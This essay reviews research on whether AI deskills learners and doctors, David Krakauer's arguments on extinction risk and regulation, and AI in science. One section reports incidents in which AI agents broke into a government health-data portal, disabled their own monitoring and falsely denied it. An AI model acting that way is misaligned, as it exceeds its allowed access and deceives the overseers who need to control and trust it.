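In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

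The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chat window running GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with extra instructions. Teachers gave it the correct solutions and common mistakes, and it offered pupils hints instead of answers.

Bastani and colleagues scored the work from 0 to 1. The figures below for the two AI groups are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of each tool.

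| Practice method | Practice score | Exam score, no tools |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

Pupils who used GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice and 17% lower in the exam. Those who used GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam.

It is tempting to conclude that GPT Base is competitive and made pupils worse at mathematics. But Krakauer's test compares pupils with their earlier selves, while the experiment compares them with other pupils. The two are related by

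S₁(AI) − S₀ = [S₁(AI) − S₁(textbook)] + [S₁(textbook) − S₀].

The first bracket is −0.054 for GPT Base and −0.004 for GPT Tutor. The second is what pupils gained from a session with the textbook, which is unknown because nobody tested them on the topic beforehand. If they gained 0.10, GPT Base pupils still improved by 0.046 and GPT Tutor pupils by 0.096, and both tools would count as complementary. If they gained 0.03, GPT Base pupils got worse. The experiment shows that pupils learned less with GPT Base than with a textbook, which is a good reason not to give it to them, but it doesn't show that they lost any skill they already had.

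Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" GPT-4 answered only about half of the practice problems correctly, so the researchers checked whether it had misled the pupils by comparing problems on which it often erred with problems on which it rarely did. Its reasoning errors sharply lowered practice scores but had little effect on the matching exam questions.

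Pupils who used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Users may therefore be poor judges of whether a tool is teaching them.

More accurate AI does not remove the problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems to solve, either alone or with an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the right answers. After 11 problems, they removed the assistant without warning and set three more. Among the 585 people left after exclusions, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%, and people who had lost the assistant skipped 8% of the questions, while those who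 had worked alone skipped 1%.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems followed immediately. Participants also received the same pay whatever they answered, so some of the drop may be due to annoyance at losing a convenience. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) provides longer-term evidence. It analyzes millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, and links generative AI to less time spent on problems and less learning from them. The researchers relied on differences in how easily a chatbot could do a problem and in whether anyone supervised the work, rather than assigning people to use AI.

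### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Experienced doctors, unlike pupils who are still learning, could lose a skill they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days.

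In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of examinations performed without it (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall was also largest at the centres with the highest rates beforehand, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

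With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. This is odd if the AI was an ordinary competitive artifact, which is supposed to help while it is in use. Either the AI did not help, or the earlier rate is a poor baseline. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classes such evidence as a "signal", meaning that it comes from a single study or an unreliable design and should prompt further research.

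*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Krakauer's test. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI system. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one. The Norwegian team measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' gain from before the AI to after it almost disappeared.

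Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the AI neither taught nor deskilled the doctors. They suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the Polish doctors' unaided work was measured while they were still using AI on other days. That is plausible, but their own study is too small to rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall in their rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland.

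The result for the inexperienced doctors is what Krakauer would predict. He counts a tool as competitive if it helps people while they use it and leaves them no better afterward, even if it doesn't make them worse. These doctors did better with the AI and kept little or none of the improvement.

The choice of measure may also hide a loss of skill. A Japanese team found that doctors' unaided adenoma detection kept improving over three years with AI in the clinic. But a letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that the examinations without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a doctor could keep a good adenoma detection rate while getting worse at finding dangerous growths.

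### The tool or the way people use it

GPT Base and GPT Tutor ran on the same model, but only the pupils who used GPT Base did worse than the textbook group. This suggests that "competitive" describes a particular design more than LLMs as a class. But the comparison doesn't show which part of the design mattered, because GPT Tutor was given both the correct solutions and instructions to withhold them.

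People also used the same assistant in different ways. Liu and colleagues asked participants in the fractions experiment how they had used it. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had an assistant, and those who ignored the assistant solved 89%. The groups had similar scores on a short test beforehand. The answer-seekers' success rate fell by 11 percentage points between that test and the final problems, while the hint-seekers' rose by 5.

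Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the less determined may have asked for more answers. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles with phases before, during and after AI help. Participants who had requested help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that this problem recurs across the research, because experimenters can assign people an interface but not a way of thinking. It also cites a trial that reversed the usual roles, with 968 participants practising empathic communication while an AI assessed and coached them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a very large effect.

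AI can be a teacher in Krakauer's sense. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. The researchers excluded sessions with low effort or frequent switching between browser tabs, so the result applies to students who were trying. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), teachers designed their own AI aids, and many built coaches that asked questions and withheld final answers.

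But withholding answers is not always enough, or always necessary. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a trial in which neither guided nor unrestricted access to AI changed scores on an unaided exam. In another trial, dental students in Cyprus prepared an assignment with either ChatGPT or an ordinary literature search. The ChatGPT group scored 0.52 standard deviations higher on a surprise exam taken without ChatGPT. The outcome depends partly on whether the AI replaces a tedious search, which may leave the student more time for learning, or the exercise itself, which removes the practice.

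A person's reasons for learning may also matter. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao points out that two programmers can submit equally good AI-assisted work even if only one of them has learned anything. Signs of AI use in people's practice records were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users linked to the teams for two elite contests. Yao explains the exception by arguing that qualifying for these contests depends on skill without AI, which selects people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it.

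Krakauer's account allows for this, since he says ancient tools became teachers "after repeated practice and training". An abacus teaches nothing to someone who only reads off the totals. He is wrong to treat LLMs as competitive by nature, but he has a good case that people tend to use them that way. Most of the adults with an assistant asked it for answers, as pupils in Turkey often did, and a general-purpose chatbot will usually provide them.

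## Extinction risk, regulation and the future of science

Well before ChatGPT, Krakauer thought people were worrying about the wrong danger. In a 2016 essay, he wrote that the deep question is how humans will reckon with their "hybrid nature", not how to stop an artificial superintelligence from harming them. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods that train neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and warned that AI could escape human control. He said he knew of no case in which less intelligent things control more intelligent ones. In June, Ian Leslie asked Krakauer what he thought of this argument.

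### The answer to Hinton

Krakauer told Leslie that the argument was confused ethically and scientifically. Algorithms already influence who gets a loan, whom the police profile and who gets bail, and he thought these problems should come first. The risk he took seriously was that AI would worsen economic inequality. On the science, he complained that Hinton had not defined "more intelligent", so nobody could tell what the claim meant. He also suspected that talk of extinction was an unconscious sales pitch, because people were secretly excited by the idea of robots devouring them.

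Leslie replied that people can worry about both kinds of harm, and that companies don't usually ask governments to regulate them, as OpenAI had. Krakauer answered that regulation can give established firms something close to a monopoly. This does happen, because a licence that a large company can easily afford may ruin a start-up. But a company can also profit from a warning that is true, and some proposals, such as a halt to training the largest models, would cost the leading companies most. Krakauer's argument is a reason to read OpenAI's proposals carefully, but it has no bearing on how large the danger is.

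Krakauer's own distinction between capability and intelligence weakens the complaint about definitions. Leslie described the worry as a system so good at its task that it does whatever the task requires, even wiping people out. Such a system would need only capability, so it would be no safer if it solved problems wastefully and failed Krakauer's test of intelligence.

Krakauer's point about autonomy is better. He compared AI to firearms, land mines and nuclear weapons, which are dangerous tools that people already know how to think about. In the extinction argument, the weapon also has a mind of its own, which he called "a very strong claim" about a program that predicts the next word. He wanted people to work out how autonomous these systems are and how much they could destroy. He said that so far they were "as dangerous as junk mail", but he acknowledged that this could change.

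### What the precedents support

Krakauer made a fuller case on The Jim Rutt Show, where he complained that the debate ignored how people had handled earlier technologies. After biologists learned to splice DNA in the 1970s, they met at Asilomar in California and voluntarily restrained their work. CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, is legal in the United States, but the Food and Drug Administration must approve any treatment that uses it. President Truman's government had a plan for controlling nuclear material by 1946, and treaties followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Deaths per mile on American roads have fallen by about 95% in a century, which he credited to measures such as traffic lights, seat belts and driving tests. He concluded that small rules few people mind are the ones that work, and that the drastic proposals for AI were ridiculous.

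The road figure is right. US government statistics give about 24.1 deaths per 100 million miles in 1921 and 1.26 in 2023, so the fall is

1 − 1.26/24.1 ≈ 0.95.

The number of deaths nevertheless tripled, from about 13,000 to about 41,000 a year, because Americans drive so much more. Krakauer was less accurate about CRISPR, which he dated to the late 1980s. Researchers first noticed the repeated DNA sequences it is named after then, but it became a gene-editing tool only in 2012.

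Asilomar suits his argument least. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the hazards. The Asilomar meeting the following February replaced most of this moratorium with safety rules but kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding. The biologists therefore paused before anyone had come to harm and negotiated the rules afterwards. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, slightly less time than the biologists had paused. Someone who admires Asilomar but calls that letter draconian needs to explain why the two cases differ. The reason may be that Berg was addressing a small community that lived largely on public grants, whereas AI companies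 are competing for a market. But if this difference makes voluntary restraint harder for AI, it strengthens the case for a law.

The nuclear rules were also substantial. The 1946 plan would have placed the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it, and the two powers built tens of thousands of warheads. The test ban of 1963 still allowed underground tests, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 eventually committed most of the world's countries to forgo nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. On a later episode of Rutt's podcast, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed a treaty to ban the race to superintelligence, and a comparison with banning uranium enrichment came up. Rutt tentatively thinks the proposal is a mistake, but the nuclear precedent supports Soares at least as well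 as it supports Krakauer. Even CRISPR is subject to a flat prohibition, as Congress has barred the FDA since 2015 from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

Cars do fit Krakauer's description, because road safety improved through trial and error, though slowly. The United States recorded its millionth road death in 1951, and Congress created federal safety standards for cars only in 1966. A country can learn this way only if people are left to study each accident, and extinction would leave nobody. Krakauer told Leslie that he is only interested in arguments with strong precedent and that the rest is metaphysics, but that rule would have excluded any worry about nuclear war in 1944.

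Rutt made a different reply during the conversation itself. He said that AI was moving much faster than cars or even the atomic bomb had, and that nobody knew what GPT-5 or GPT-6 would be able to do. He added that anyone could adapt a small model leaked from Meta for about $1,000, whereas the first atomic bomb had cost around $300 billion in today's money (the true figure is closer to $30 billion). Still, he expected machines to surpass people someday, but not soon, and he thought much of the alarm about current systems was a bid for resources. He also gave Krakauer another precedent. Around the turn of the century, people feared that self-copying nanomachines would consume the world. This didn't happen, and he knew of no regulation that had been imposed to prevent it.

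### Agents that nobody told to misbehave

Krakauer was calm in 2023 partly because chatbots only produced text. Developers have since built agents, which are LLMs connected to tools that let them run programs, use websites and work through long tasks with little supervision. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent broke into an Australian government portal for health data in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

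Two other cases are closer to the worry Leslie described. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the system monitoring them, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents answer much of Krakauer's question about autonomy. Unlike junk mail, the agents took consequential steps that nobody had requested, and some of those steps made them harder to supervise. The incidents also weaken his objection that the danger is purely theoretical, since continuing a task past the limits people set is a small version of what Leslie described.

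These three cases are much weaker evidence about how much an agent could destroy. None shows an agent trying to harm people, or one that could have survived a determined attempt to switch it off. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how common such behaviour is, because the company chose what to publish and the total number of agent runs is not public. Someone who already expected extinction will see early signs in these cases, and Krakauer could reasonably see faulty tools that need better rules. But he can no longer say, as he did to Leslie, that there is "no evidence", because a small loss of control is evidence about whether a larger one could happen.

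### Prediction without understanding

Krakauer is much more welcoming to AI in science. Leslie reports that Krakauer calls machine learning an "algorithmic telescope" and considers AI the future of science. But he worries that scientists will be able to predict things they can't explain. He set out this concern in "At the limits of thought", an April 2020 Aeon essay that Mind Matters' *Will Ideas or Algorithms Rule Science Tomorrow?* (2020) quotes at length. He wrote that understanding satisfies curiosity with stories about cause and effect, while prediction satisfies desires. Physics provided both at once, because its laws were short enough to grasp and accurate enough to use. In the study of cells, brains, markets and climates, scientists can have prediction without understanding. An algorithm can link a disease to thousands of factors in genomic data and often be right, yet nobody can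 reconstruct how it reached its answer. In the Santa Fe Institute's summary of the essay, scientific instruments used to deepen natural understanding, but the new ones often defy it.

Neuroscience illustrates what scientists stand to lose. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical pulse of a nerve cell with four-variable equations that both predicted and explained it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares what AI now offers the field to astronomy's thousand years of epicycles.

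Krakauer told Rutt that many complex systems may have no short law. Their behaviour has regularities, but these depend on so many variables at once that nobody could write them down briefly. As evidence, he pointed to a surprising result in machine learning. When engineers add parameters to a model, its predictions on new data at first get worse, as statisticians would expect, but beyond a certain size they improve again. He calls the models beyond that size "superhuman". He suggested that students may one day need two classes on the same subject, one to understand it and one to use it.

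Mind Matters, which belongs to a centre that argues for human exceptionalism, read the essay as a vision of science handed over to machines, and asked how anyone would know that an AI judge was fair if nobody understood its verdicts. That is a good question about courts, where people are owed reasons, but it has less force for predictions of a protein's shape, which a laboratory can check by measurement. Mind Matters also misses Krakauer's aim, because he ends the essay by calling for a science that would "harmonise the human dream of understanding" with the machines' output.

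### From a network to a formula

He gave Rutt a recipe for this:

1. Train a large neural network until it predicts the phenomenon well. The network now stands in for the phenomenon.
2. Prune the network by removing connections, until it is about as small as it can be and still predict.
3. Use symbolic regression to find short formulas that reproduce what the remaining parts do. One common method starts with random formulas, keeps those that are simple and accurate, combines and alters them, and repeats.

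Scientists would keep the large network for prediction and use the formulas for understanding. Krakauer gave the example of the astrophysicist Miles Cranmer, who he said had found a new, compact description of how dark energy behaves.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used a type of network whose layout matches the problem. Each body in a simulation is a node. A small network f takes the properties of two bodies, v₁ and v₂, and produces a list of numbers called a message. The messages that arrive at a body are added up, and a second small network g turns the sum into that body's acceleration:

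accelerationᵢ = g(vᵢ, Σⱼ f(vᵢ, vⱼ)).

Newton's mechanics has this form. If f is the force between two bodies, then g just divides the total force by the mass. Splitting the problem also makes the formulas much easier to find. If there are a billion candidates for f and a billion for g, searching for both together means checking 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for each separately means checking only two billion candidates.

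The researchers did not prune a finished network, as in Krakauer's version. They encouraged compactness during training, either by allowing only as many numbers in a message as the simulation had dimensions, or by allowing 100 and adding a penalty for large ones. They then checked how closely the messages matched the true forces. These are the R² values for three of their two-dimensional simulations:

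| Simulated force | 100 numbers, no penalty | 2 numbers | 100 numbers, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity (1/r²) | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

Pressure to keep the messages compact usually made them represent the forces, and symbolic regression could then recover known laws from them. Without that pressure, the messages bore almost no relation to the forces. The result for charges is a reason for caution, because the penalty failed there and only the two-number limit worked. A researcher can set that limit only by knowing or guessing how many numbers the law needs.

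Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. It concerned dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity holds galaxies together, not dark energy, the name for whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe. Nothing in the dataset moved, although Krakauer also described the result as equations of motion. Using a detailed simulation, the researchers trained a network to predict the density of a clump of dark matter from the clumps around it, and symbolic regression turned this into a new formula. The formula predicted better than the network on data unlike the training data.

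That last result supports Krakauer's recipe but complicates his division of labour. If the short formula can also predict better, scientists shouldn't always leave prediction to the large network. However, the result depended on people having already built the right structure into the network. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer without such structure on orbits and recovered only wrong laws from it.

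The recipe may also fail on the problem it is supposed to solve, because Krakauer expects the regularities of societies and brains to be irreducibly complicated. If they are, pruning will destroy the prediction before it uncovers a formula. He hopes for something in between, with averages less crude than those scientists take today, and perhaps one day a theory of markets that works. The published successes come mostly from physics, where there were short laws to find. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the search for equations by computer goes back at least to LAGRANGE, a 1993 program that looked for the differential equations behind changing systems. Researchers now have a benchmark, Science-Gym, in which an AI agent must also design the experiments and collect the data before it infers the equation.

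### What is left for scientists

Krakauer told Rutt in 2023 that LLMs are reference works for established knowledge, not engines of discovery. The mathematics of 2026 has made that view hard to maintain. In *Science After Super Intelligence*, published in Nautilus on 19 November 2026, he and Christopher Kempes, a colleague at the institute, ask what scientists would have left to do if machines solved every practical problem faster than people can.

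Kempes and Krakauer think scientists would still have plenty to do. They imagine an alien species that arrives already knowing everything human scientists hope to discover. People would have to find a way to communicate with it, learn what it knows, perhaps over generations, and argue about what the differences between its knowledge and theirs mean. Kempes and Krakauer think only someone who values science purely for its useful results would expect the aliens to put scientists out of work. In their view, technology is largely about doing a task as well as possible, while science is often a search for understanding whose benefits nobody can foresee.

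They support this with three cases in which people carried on after machines outperformed them. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet more people play than ever, and grandmasters use the programs as coaches. A Bugatti could cover a marathon's distance in around 12 minutes, about a tenth of Sebastian Sawe's record time, and nobody thinks less of Sawe. Quartz watches nearly destroyed the Swiss watch industry in the 1970s, but it recovered by making increasingly ingenious mechanical watches.

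The car and the runner come from the interview with Leslie, and the contrast between usefulness and understanding is the theme of the Aeon essay. But Krakauer now concedes more than he did. In 2023 he mocked talk of a "super-sentient alien intelligence", and now he uses an alien to make his own argument. He and Kempes attribute the prediction of such an intelligence to AI researchers and do not endorse it, but his defence of human science no longer depends on machines being unable to discover things. He has also softened on AI as a teacher, at least in chess. A year earlier he had classed LLMs among the tools that leave their users no better.

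The alien story assumes a visitor that leaves people free to study it, an assumption Hinton doubts. The comparison with watches is also less encouraging than it sounds, because employment in the Swiss industry fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to just over 30,000 by the mid-1980s, and the surviving companies sell watches largely as luxuries. Chess players and marathon runners need only an audience or their own enjoyment, but particle accelerators need public money, which governments provide mainly because they expect something useful in return. Krakauer raised this problem in 2023, when he asked Rutt whether society would keep tolerating a science that offered only understanding.

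In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Mohseni (2026) offers a more practical reason to keep people involved, one meant to hold even if AI outperforms them. Mohseni argues that scientists may delegate a task to AI only if their community can still explain, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so. Accountable humans must also decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. Understanding then becomes a safeguard that the public has reason to pay for, because people need to be able to contest the output of their machines in order to correct them.

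That condition may be difficult to meet. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that AI may express its discoveries in concepts that do not map onto human ones, in a form suited to other AIs. Krakauer's recipe would help only if the resulting formula used quantities people recognise. Understanding may also not remain unique to humans. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want to turn understanding, curiosity and surprise into goals that a machine can compute and pursue, without taking the human versions as the standard.
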